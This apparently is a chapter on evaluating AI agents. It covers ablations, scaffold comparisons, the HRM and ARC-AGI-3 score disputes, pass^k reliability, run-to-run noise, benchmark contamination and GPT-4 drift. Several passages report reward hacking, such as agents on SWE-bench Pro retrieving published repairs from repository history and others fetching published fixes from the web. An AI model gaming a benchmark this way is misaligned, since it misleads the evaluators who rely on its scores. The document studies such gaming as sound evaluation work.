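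Removing a part can also change something the evaluator did not mean to test. For example, removing an agent's written plan also shortens its prompt. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, dealt with this by replacing the plan instead. Agents handling customer service tasks for a shop received either a plan for the task or the same number of words from the shop's policy in shuffled order. Over 265 matched pairs of runs, the real plans raised the success rate by 7.17 points (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36).

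The shuffled text did not clearly hurt the agents compared with no added text, so the gain probably came from what the plans contained. But somebody wrote those plans by hand in advance, and Zhang and colleagues have no full record of what the writer knew. If that included things an agent could not have known at the start, the result overstates the value of ordinary planning.

Closing off sources of answers can have larger effects. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain tested agents on SWE-bench Pro, which uses real software faults that programmers have since repaired. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% under ordinary conditions and 73.0% when Jain sealed the repositories' history and restricted internet access. He made both changes together, so the 14.1-point drop cannot be attributed to the internet restriction alone.

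A judge model had classified 63% of the successful runs as ones where the agent retrieved the repair. Those runs account for about 55 of the 87.1 points, so if the agent had failed all of those tasks without access, its score would have fallen to about 32%. The score fell by only 14.1 points, so the agent apparently solved about three quarters of those tasks some other way. That drop is a reasonable estimate of how much retrieval inflated the score, but not of how often the agent retrieved an answer.

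Some of the drop may also come from losing access to documentation a programmer would ordinarily read, since the restricted agent could reach sites for installing software packages but not that documentation. Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes its own private benchmark, but its model Composer 2.5 fell even more, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

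### What carried the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score

Ablations can also test a developer's explanation for a good score. In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, reported that their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) had scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a rule, and the system has to apply the rule to a new grid. HRM has only 27 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and its developers reported using only 1,000 training tasks. They credited its brain-inspired architecture for the score, which has a slow module for planning and a fast one for working out the details.

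*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, examined both HRM's score and the explanation for it. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden tasks, nine points lower than on the public tasks. ARC Prize considered this drop to be on the high side of normal variation, but would have expected a much larger one if HRM had merely fitted the public tasks. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%.

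The researchers then replaced HRM's two-module architecture with a same-sized transformer, the standard design for language models, and kept the rest of the training and testing process the same. The transformer came within about five points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. HRM also used more computation, which may explain some of the gap. When each network made only one prediction, without refining it, their scores were about equal.

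A less publicised part, the refinement loop, mattered much more. HRM feeds its predicted grid back into itself to refine it, and a learned signal determines when to stop. Allowing one refinement instead of none raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Using the learned signal instead of always running 16 passes changed the score by only a few points.

The refinement loop helped mainly during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but tested with a single pass scored more than 15 points higher than one trained and tested with a single pass. Removing the loop only at test time would have made it look far less important than it was.

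ARC Prize also changed the training data. HRM's makers had trained it on 960 tasks: 400 from the benchmark's training set, 160 from a related benchmark called ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation tasks themselves. HRM trained only on the worked examples from the evaluation tasks, so it never saw the answers it had to give. It still scored 31% when ARC Prize trained it without the other 560 tasks. Most of its performance therefore came from learning the rules of the test puzzles from their own examples, with comparatively little from skills learned on other puzzles.

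Even the 31% may be partly due to learning from other puzzles, because training on some of the 400 evaluation tasks could have improved performance on others. Training a separate network on each task would remove this effect. ARC Prize did not have time to try this, but guessed that the score would be close to the 21% achieved by an earlier method that works this way.

The last set of ablations varied the number of altered copies of each puzzle in the training data. HRM's makers had used 1,000 copies per puzzle, with the grids rotated, flipped or recoloured, but 300 gave nearly the same score, and 30 came within 4% of the maximum.

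According to these results, most of the credit given to the two-module architecture belongs to the refinement loop and the training on the test puzzles' examples. The architecture may still have contributed. On 400 tasks, the difference between two independent scores of around 40% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a five-point gap is compatible with no benefit or a moderate one, but a doubling of the score is far too large to be due to chance.

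At test time, HRM receives only the input grid and an identifier for the puzzle, without the worked examples, so it has to learn during training which rule goes with which identifier. This version of HRM therefore can't give a sensible answer to a new puzzle without more training, and its score of 41% doesn't show that limitation.

### Swapping the scaffold

Changing a scaffold replaces many parts at once. Epoch AI found swings of up to 15 points on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that the effect can be large. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports similar gaps. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of three related models, scored 37.4% with a plain command-line scaffold and 52.1% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold. The full-sized GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with the plain scaffold, slightly below nano's score with Codex.

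Liu and Han found much smaller effects. They ran seven models in three scaffolds that programmers use at work (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and also re-ran the models with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks they used from SWE-bench Verified, swapping the scaffold changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as an unchanged re-run. Four of the models also attempted a larger set of about 450 tasks. Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of the 12 comparisons on that set.

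Epoch AI and Liu and Han disagree partly because Epoch AI reports the largest swings and Liu and Han report the typical ones. Many earlier comparisons also ran each combination only once, or connected some scaffolds to the benchmark better than others. Liu and Han cite a study where one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Internet access may also have contributed. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs. When a test allows web access, a scaffold could score highest just because it has better web tools.

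Some pairings of model and scaffold did matter. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by eight or nine points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. *Harness-Bench* (2026) gives further evidence that such differences are not just luck, because choosing the best scaffold for each model, instead of one for all, raised the share of held-out tasks with full marks in all 20 repetitions.

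*ClawProBench* (Xiao, August 2026) compares three scaffolds using the same four models, 68 workplace-style tasks, required results and scoring. Each pairing of model and scaffold had three attempts per task. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines correctness with the quality and efficiency of the work. The number in brackets is how many of the 68 tasks the agent passed on all three attempts.

| Model | OpenClaw | IronClaw | NanoClaw |
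|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.662 (28) | 0.691 (28) | 0.703 (28) |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.641 (22) | 0.609 (20) | 0.677 (23) |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.643 (27) | 0.674 (30) | 0.602 (18) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.639 (19) | 0.596 (11) | 0.642 (24) |

No scaffold was best for every model. By score, Qwen ranked second of the four models in OpenClaw and IronClaw but last in NanoClaw. DeepSeek passed more than twice as many tasks reliably in NanoClaw as in IronClaw. However, DeepSeek's count also ranged from 15 to 25 across releases of OpenClaw alone. Xiao did not compare repeat runs of the same setup, so chance may account for some of both differences. The scaffolds also differed in prompts, tools and safety checks, and the comparison does not show which of these mattered.

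### One model with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%

The best-known dispute over a scaffold concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that come without instructions. An agent has to find out how each game works and is scored on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the model a best score of 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize calls these set-ups harnesses, but the important difference is in what the scaffold lets the model keep from one action to the next.

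In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning, and OpenAI's software compresses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
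| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, so the comparable Astra score is 62.7%. Many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Sol's score with the 99.9% instead, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

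OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness gives a misleading picture of its models. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and its oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised the older material, Sol scored 38.3%. OpenAI changed both settings at once, so the result does not show how much each contributed to the gain. OpenAI says it trains and sells its models with both features, which would make the official harness the unnatural condition.

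ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same interface, and because ARC Prize expects a future artificial general intelligence to cope with those conditions. A harness designed by one provider cannot allow the same comparison, and outsiders cannot read the reasoning it retains.

Whether Astra's 99.9% can be credited to the model depends partly on what the harness adds. The Provider Adapter lets the model use its own earlier work but does not supply a game's rules or a program for solving it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) warns that a scaffold that makes all the important decisions can hide every difference between models. That does not seem to have happened here, since Sol scored only 38.3% with similar features, although Sol played the public games and Astra played the hidden ones. Much of Astra's performance must therefore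 come from the model. In a third set-up, Astra could run code and wrote its own maze solvers. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested had no such tools.

Both scores describe the model and its scaffold together. The model needed a set-up that preserved its reasoning to score 99.9%, and the notes and note-keeping rules behind the 62.7% score are also parts of a scaffold. The higher score is more relevant to a company that will use Astra with OpenAI's features, while the lower one is better for comparing Astra with another company's model. Epoch AI draws a similar distinction for coding tests, where a standard scaffold is usually enough to compare models, but finding out how much the best systems can do requires testing the leading products.

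### Losses that do not add up

Reasoning effort changed Astra's score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about three in the Provider Adapter. The effect of reasoning effort therefore depends on the harness, which statisticians call an interaction.

Suppose an agent has a tool for running code and a notebook that keeps results from earlier steps. It scores 20% with neither part, 30% with either one alone, and 60% with both. Removing either part from the full system lowers the score by 30 points. These two losses add up to 60 points, but the two parts together raised the score by only 40.

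If two parts of an agent each add 10 points alone and 40 points together, 20 of those points appear only when both parts are present. Removing either part loses its own 10 points and the shared 20. The two losses sum to 60, more than the full gain of 40, because the shared points are counted twice. Ablation losses therefore don't show each part's share of the gain. Adding each part separately to the bare agent gives a total of only 20, because neither test includes the shared points.

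When one part can replace another, the losses from removing each separately can also add up to less than the loss from removing both. If the agent can find a repair both in the repository's history and on the web, closing only one source may not lower its score. An evaluator who tested them separately would then conclude that neither mattered. Jain's decision to close both therefore makes sense, even though he cannot tell how much of the drop came from each.

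The Shapley value, from game theory, gives shares that do add up to the total gain. It averages the points a part adds over every order in which someone could assemble the system. In the example, the code tool adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, for an average of 20. The notebook also averages 20, so the shares sum to 40. Splitting the shared 20 points evenly is a convention rather than a finding about the agent, because the agent gains those points only when it has both parts.

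In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five parts: tools, planning instructions, memory, structured reasoning and self-review. The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on questions that require combining several facts. The model averaged 0.233 out of 1 over ten repetitions with tools alone, compared with 0.177 with all five parts. Planning instructions lowered the score on average across the combinations (their Shapley value was negative). Adding self-review to tools lowered the small model's score by 0.072 but raised the larger Llama-3.1-70B's score by the same amount.

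Adding parts made almost no difference with Claude Haiku 4.5, the most capable model Liu tested, so these figures are a poor guide to what current agents need. They do show that a part can help one model and hurt another. Measuring these effects takes many runs because each additional part doubles the number of combinations, so an agent with ten parts has 1,024.

### From a drop to an explanation

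A part can be necessary without explaining how a system succeeds. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) tested another small network that, like HRM, receives an identifier for each puzzle. Replacing the correct identifier with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero. The network needs the identifier, but that doesn't explain how the network turns one grid into another. If the identifier works as it does in HRM, it selects which learned rule the network applies, and the rule itself is stored elsewhere.

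A random identifier is also an input that the network was never trained on. A system can fail because a test condition is unfamiliar, even if it relied little on the missing part. A test condition can also break the software itself. OpenCode, for example, downloads one of its search programs the first time an agent needs it, which fails when internet access is blocked. Liu and Han installed the program in advance because a missing file would otherwise have caused some of OpenCode's losses.

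Efforts to make a comparison fair can introduce a second change. *AutoLab* (2026) moved four models to a scaffold designed for short repairs, and the models tended to stop too early on long optimisation tasks. The study therefore added instructions to be aggressive and keep going. This gave the new scaffold a fairer chance, but any difference in score then reflected both the scaffold and the instructions.

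In *How to benchmark*, Scherer (2026) suggests a way to check an explanation for why one computer program is faster than another. If a researcher thinks program A beats program B because of one fast function, he advises giving A a slow version of that function and seeing whether it becomes about as slow as B. If the change removes only some of the difference, something else is also responsible.

The same check would work for OpenCode's deficit of eight or nine points with Qwen3.8-27B. Liu and Han noticed that the deficit was associated with answers that hit a length limit, which OpenCode does not continue. An evaluator could make OpenCode continue these answers and change nothing else. The cut-off answers would be a good explanation if this recovered most of the deficit, but if it recovered only two points, most of the deficit would remain unexplained.

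## Repeating the test and changing its details

Developers often run a benchmark once, with one wording of each task, and publish the result. To check whether the score will last, a tester can repeat the test unchanged or change details that should not matter, such as the names in a question. Psychologists do both with tests for people. Test-retest reliability is how closely people's results match when they take the same test again, and parallel-forms reliability is how closely results match between two versions of a test meant to measure the same thing.

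*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a gamble. A model had to choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a certain payment of between 5 and 15 tokens. From its choices, the researchers estimated the certain payment that it valued as much as the gamble. They measured how much this estimate varied when they repeated the same prompt, and how much it varied when they changed the order of the options, the answer format or the wording.

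For Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, the estimate varied by at most 0.034 tokens across repeats, and most changes to the test's details made no difference. For Claude Opus 5, it varied by 0.312 tokens across repeats, and by 1.459 tokens depending on whether all the payments appeared together or one at a time. These figures measure spread, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although Mikaelson and colleagues describe it as the most stable.

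These results concern choices rather than capability, because the gamble has no right answer. When a benchmark's tasks do have right answers, testers can also measure the share of tasks a system gets right on every attempt.

### Succeeding on every attempt

The usual measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The τ-Bench audit used it with k = 5. Yao and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *τ-bench* for work such as customer service, where an agent has to be right consistently. The older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it suits tasks such as coding when good tests can identify the attempt that worked.

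Suppose two systems both score 60% on a single run. One always solves the same 60% of the tasks, so its pass^5 is also 60%. The other has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so its pass^5 is 0.6^5, or about 8%. If a user could check five attempts and keep the best, the second system would do better, with a pass@5 of about 99% compared with 60%.

Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

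C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n runs, and C(c, k) is the number of those choices in which every run succeeded. For six successes in eight runs and k = 3, the estimate is 20/56, or about 0.36. The benchmark's pass^k is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves that the simpler method of raising the observed success rate to the power k, which gives 0.75^3 or about 0.42 here, overestimates pass^k on average. For example, an agent with a 0.5 chance of success on each run has a true pass^2 of 0.25. In two runs, it has a 0.25 chance of succeeding twice, a 0.5 chance of succeeding once and a 0.25 chance of failing both times. The simpler method gives 1, 0.25 and 0 in these cases, for a weighted average of 0.375. The counting method gives 1, 0 and 0, for a weighted average of 0.25, which matches the true value.

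The counting method gives zero whenever an agent has fewer than k successes, so it cannot distinguish between agents on tasks that are hard for all of them. For that reason, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, used the simple method despite its bias.

Recent models are still inconsistent on long tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gave nine models four attempts at each of 69 programming tasks that require an agent to keep building on its own code. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 17.8% of attempts and solved 24.6% of the tasks at least once. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of attempts but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once.

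If Argon had solved the same tasks on every run, it would have solved 10.1% of all tasks at least once. If it had the same chance on every task, it would have solved about 35%. It actually solved 27.5%, which is closer to the second figure. For Fable, the two figures are 17.8% and about 54%, and it actually solved 24.6%, which is close to the first. Argon's lead in tasks solved at least once is only two tasks, so it means little, but Fable's greater consistency gives a company that wants unattended work done a clear reason to prefer it.

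### Whether reliability rises with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has lagged behind capability in models ranging from early 2024 releases to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They tested the models on 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web research and working with files, and 26 τ-bench airline tasks that a separate review had found sound. They ran each task five times. They also paraphrased the instructions, changed the format of data and tools, made some tool calls fail, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

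One of their twelve metrics, outcome consistency, is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent passed the task. A task that the agent always passes or always fails contributes 1, and a task that it passes half the time contributes 0. The steady system with a score of 60% would get 1. The unsteady one would get 0.04 with a large number of runs, although with only five runs per task, lucky and unlucky streaks would raise this to about 0.23 on average.

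Accuracy rose steadily with newer models on both benchmarks. Overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed. Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but several lost accuracy on GAIA when the researchers paraphrased the instructions.

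Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. The consistency formula may also contribute, because it scores an agent that fails a task every time as perfectly consistent on that task. Consistent failure doesn't raise pass^k, but pass^k mixes reliability with accuracy, so neither measure is enough alone.

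Reliability is worth measuring separately because current models are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks, and developers keep writing harder ones. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would be reliable anyway, since it would never fail. A more important concern is that their study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and a different scaffold could change an agent's reliability as well as its score.

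### How far a score moves on its own

The agents in that study varied between runs even though the researchers had set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, but even at zero, small rounding differences that depend on how busy a server is can change an output.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this leftover variation in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*. They used 150 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where a model has to turn a request into a correctly formed call to a tool, and ran Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.5 Flash ten times each at temperature zero. The difference between two runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 0.28 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.91 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only one, three and four of the 150 tasks, respectively, changed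 between pass and fail across the ten runs.

The researchers then reworded the requests in four ways without changing their meaning, for instance by adding a general instruction to use the tools. Each model's average score stayed within about two points, and the larger Llama model's hardly changed. But the models passed somewhat different tasks under each wording.

In the audit, individual task results varied about 4.5 times as much after rewording as after repetition for the small Llama, about 1.7 times as much for Gemini, and about the same amount for the larger Llama. These ratios use the task-level spread for repeats given in the audit's appendix. The audit itself reports ratios of 11 to 58, but these are misleading because they compare the spread of individual task results after rewording with the spread of whole-benchmark scores after repetition. An average over 150 tasks naturally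 varies much less than a single result.

Small differences also have little chance to build up in a single tool call. An agent that opens a different file at step 3 may be working on a different repair by step 30, so these figures are a poor guide to noise in long runs. The amount of noise also depends on the type of score. In *ProductWebBench* (2026), which tests how well agents work on websites, graded scores for single tasks varied by about 0.09 even at temperature zero, while the pass-or-fail verdict stayed the same in all 15 replays.

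Sometimes a test gives different results even when no agent is involved. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, examined three benchmarks in which agents must make software run faster. Each task has a reference solution by a human programmer. The researchers ran these solutions three times on each of four types of cloud computer and checked whether they still met the benchmark's own standard for a valid improvement. The solutions met the standard in every run for 411 of 498 tasks on SWE-fficiency, 39 of 102 on GSO and 11 of 140 on SWE-Perf.

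In SWE-Perf, the median reference solution changed the running time by just 0.03%, while timings typically varied by 1.41 percentage points. That variation was not unusually large, but the target change was so small that no number of repeated attempts by an agent would correct for it.

Repeated runs also don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between tasks from variation between runs of the same task. The steady system could attempt its 200 tasks a hundred times and score 60% every time, but its score would typically have differed by three or four points if the benchmark's makers had chosen 200 other tasks of the same kind.

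### Rebuilt and altered tests

Researchers can measure how much the choice of tasks affects scores by building the test again. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell, but the ranking of models hardly changed. They found the same pattern with CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark.

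Harder new images explain the fall better than the possibility that years of competition had fitted the models to the old ones. If the models had overfitted in this way, each point gained on the old test should have brought less than a point on the new one. Instead, it brought about 1.1 points on ImageNet and 1.7 on CIFAR-10.

The best-known altered test for language models is a version of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) turned GSM8K questions into templates to generate new versions with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested did fairly well with new names but worse with new numbers. According to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a forum post about the paper, adding a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer lowered scores by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models might be matching patterns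 rather than reasoning logically.

Two later papers criticized the original paper's statistics. *Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) used the original paper as a case study in why evaluations need proper statistical analysis. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-tested 20 open models, accounting for differences in question difficulty. Under the original prompt format, only eight models' scores changed significantly. Długosz and colleagues also found that the numbers in the main altered set were larger on average than those in GSM8K, contrary to the original paper's claim. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, so a model that reasons soundly but makes multiplication errors would also lose points.

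Some models' results did change, though, and Długosz and colleagues found different weaknesses among these models, including poor arithmetic and trouble keeping track of which quantity was which. The original experiment did not separate these causes, so it could not support the general claim about language models.

More recent models lose very little accuracy on the same test. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy was 1.3 points lower on the altered questions. It got the original right and the altered version wrong in 1.8% of pairs, so it must have done the reverse in about 0.5%. GSM8K is now easy for such models, so this result is weak evidence of how they handle altered versions of problems near the limit of their ability.

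*VeRA* (2026) tested 16 models on harder problems, including ones from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose problems circulate widely online. The researchers rewrote each problem as a specification that could generate versions with new numbers and correct answers. They did the same for Beyond-AIME, a similarly difficult set that far fewer people use. If new numbers made the problems harder, scores on both sets should have fallen. The AIME scores fell 13.2 points more than the Beyond-AIME scores (95% interval 9.9 to 16.4), and the extra drop appeared in all 16 models. The average score on another of the study's four benchmarks did not fall.

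That is strong evidence that familiarity had raised the AIME scores, though it depends on the assumption that changing the numbers makes both sets harder by about the same amount. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that new numbers change a problem's mathematical constraints, and a competition problem may have a neat solution only with the numbers its author chose.

Altering a problem can also make it easier. *RePro* (2026) rewrote problems from the MATH benchmark and used formal proofs to confirm that the new versions were valid and had correct answers. Many models, especially small ones, did worse on the new versions. Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1 points on the easiest level. But some models improved, often because the rewriting had clarified a condition or removed the need for a diagram. An average over all models would have hidden both the losses and the gains.

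### What a drop can mean

Suppose the makers of the booking benchmark replace its 200 tasks with 200 newer software faults, and the agent's score falls from 62% to 50%. The agent may have memorised repairs to the old faults, the new faults may be harder, the makers may have removed a shortcut such as the later versions in the repository's history, or the drop may be noise. More than one of these explanations may be true, but different controls help to separate them.

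| Explanations to separate | Control | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, or any of the other three | Repeat both versions several times, and allow for the chance choice of tasks | A drop within the expected variation may be noise |
| A removed shortcut, or memorised or harder tasks | Close the shortcut in the old version and change nothing else | If the old score falls, the shortcut had raised it. If it holds, memory or difficulty is more likely |
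| Memorised old tasks, or harder new ones | Make the same change to equally hard tasks that few models have seen | If that score falls as much, the change made the tasks harder. If it holds, memory is more likely |

With 200 tasks in each version, a 12-point drop would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, so noise is an unlikely explanation. In the earlier example, closing off the history lowered the agent's score on the old tasks from 62% to 50%. If the same happened here, the shortcut alone could explain the drop, even if the new faults were no harder.

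The way testers choose tasks can itself cause scores to drop. *Reveree* (2026) renamed and paraphrased security puzzles in which an agent has to take a program apart to find a hidden string. On one set, the scores of Claude Opus 4.7, Codex and GPT-5 fell by at most five points. But the study scored each model only on puzzles that model had already solved, so every model started at 100% and its score could only stay the same or fall. An agent with a 0.8 chance of solving each puzzle would lose 20 points on average in such a test, even if the puzzles were unchanged. Re-running the original puzzles would show how much of the drop to expect from chance. Without that control, a drop of five points or less is not evidence that renaming hurt the agents.

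The effect of a lenient grader is easier to isolate, because testers can grade the same work again. *SWE-ABS* (2026) regraded leading agents' work on SWE-bench Verified with stricter tests, which lowered their scores by roughly 10 to 16 points. The rankings also changed. An agent built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 75.0% to 64.2% but rose from eighth place to second, while one built on Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 74.4% to 58.0% and dropped from 14th to 19th. Memorised or harder tasks can't explain the lower scores, because the tasks were the same.

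Memorisation sometimes leaves direct evidence. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied 20 benchmarks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* and found that some base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for these items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the ranking. The adjusted score may be too low, because a model could also have been able to solve a question it had memorised, or too high, because a model can recognise an answer without being able to reproduce the whole item.

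*Beyond Compression* (2026) tests each of 100 competition problems in its original wording, in three paraphrases, with three new sets of numbers, and in five translations. The model attempts each original 48 times and each variant 16 times, so testers can see how much its results vary when the problem stays the same. A model that depends on the exact wording should do worse on the paraphrases. A model that has memorised the answers may pass the paraphrases, because the answers are the same, but should fail when the numbers change.

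If a model's score drops only on the problems with new numbers, the cause could still be harder arithmetic. The 100 problems include 30 from AIME 2025 and 30 from AIME 2026, so a tester could compare the drop for each year. A model whose training ended between the two competitions could have memorised the 2025 problems but not the 2026 ones. For that model, a similar drop in both years would suggest harder arithmetic, while a drop only in 2025 would suggest memorisation.

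## Whether performance lasts over time and carries over to use

A new version of a test can lower a system's score even when the system has not changed. The system itself can also change between tests. Most companies use hosted models, which run on the developer's computers, and the developer can update these models without telling those companies what is different.

The best-known dispute over such an update concerns GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the model's March and June versions. For the first version of their paper, they asked both models whether each of 500 numbers was prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that the share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

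Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A system that always answered "prime" would score 100% without checking anything, and one that always answered "not prime" would score 0%. GPT-4's score could therefore have fallen because the model had lost the ability to recognise primes, or because it never had the ability and its usual guess had changed.

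*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published by AI as Normal Technology, reports the effect of adding 500 composite numbers to a test that had used only primes. Each was the product of two primes, neither below 30, so a model could not identify it as composite from something as simple as an even last digit. If the March version of GPT-4 could recognise primes, it should have got most of these numbers right, but it almost always called them prime. The June version almost always called them composite, as it had the primes. On this evidence, neither version could do the task.

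Chen and colleagues later revised their test to include 500 composite numbers chosen at random between 1,000 and 20,000. On the revised test, accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the later one. The March score may not reflect real skill, because a system that looked only at the last digit would also score about 84%, since about 67% of the composite numbers in that range end in an even digit or a 5.

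| Way of answering | Primes | Random composites | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Last digit only | 100% | 67% | 84% |
| Correct method | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The March figure for composites assumes that the revised test kept the original primes. Chen and colleagues report that the March version recognised composites divisible by 2 or 5, but it also wrote that 4,323 divided by 3 leaves a remainder, which is false. The June version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite. (The paper prints 99.7%, but the two figures it adds come to 98.7%.)

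The prime-number results are therefore poor evidence of a lost ability. A second task in the revised study is better evidence that something useful had changed. The models had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 83.6% to 35.2%.

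The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The March version wrote about 2,160 characters per answer, while the June version wrote about ten and did not give the requested reasoning. When the researchers did not ask for reasoning, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. The June version apparently could not do the calculation without writing out the steps, and it had stopped writing them out.

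Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between capability, which a model acquires in its long and expensive initial training, and behaviour, which developers regularly adjust afterwards with cheaper training. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, and thought users might need slightly different prompts to bring it out. That is also a reasonable explanation for the results on happy numbers. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability, because software that sends the old prompt will get worse answers either way.

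### Hosted models since 2023

OpenAI also offers dated snapshots, which it says lock a model to one version. In *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, Pereira (2026) ran a snapshot of GPT-5.4 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, in April and May 2026, then repeated the run in August to check whether the snapshot had stayed the same. The score fell from 93% to 92%, with one task changing from fail to pass and three from pass to fail.

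The 95% interval for the change runs from a four-point loss to a one-point gain, so there was no clear drift, though a small decline is possible. HumanEval is also so easy for this model that it would not reveal a change that affected only long or difficult work.

An earlier check in June, on 30 of the tasks, had seemed to show the model improving from 63% to 77%. Those 30 included all 11 tasks the model had failed in the spring, but only 19 of the 153 it had passed. As with the security puzzles in *Reveree*, choosing tasks by their earlier results biases the comparison, this time towards an apparent improvement. The model passed at least four of the 11 in June but only one in August, so results on the hardest tasks seem to vary from run to run.

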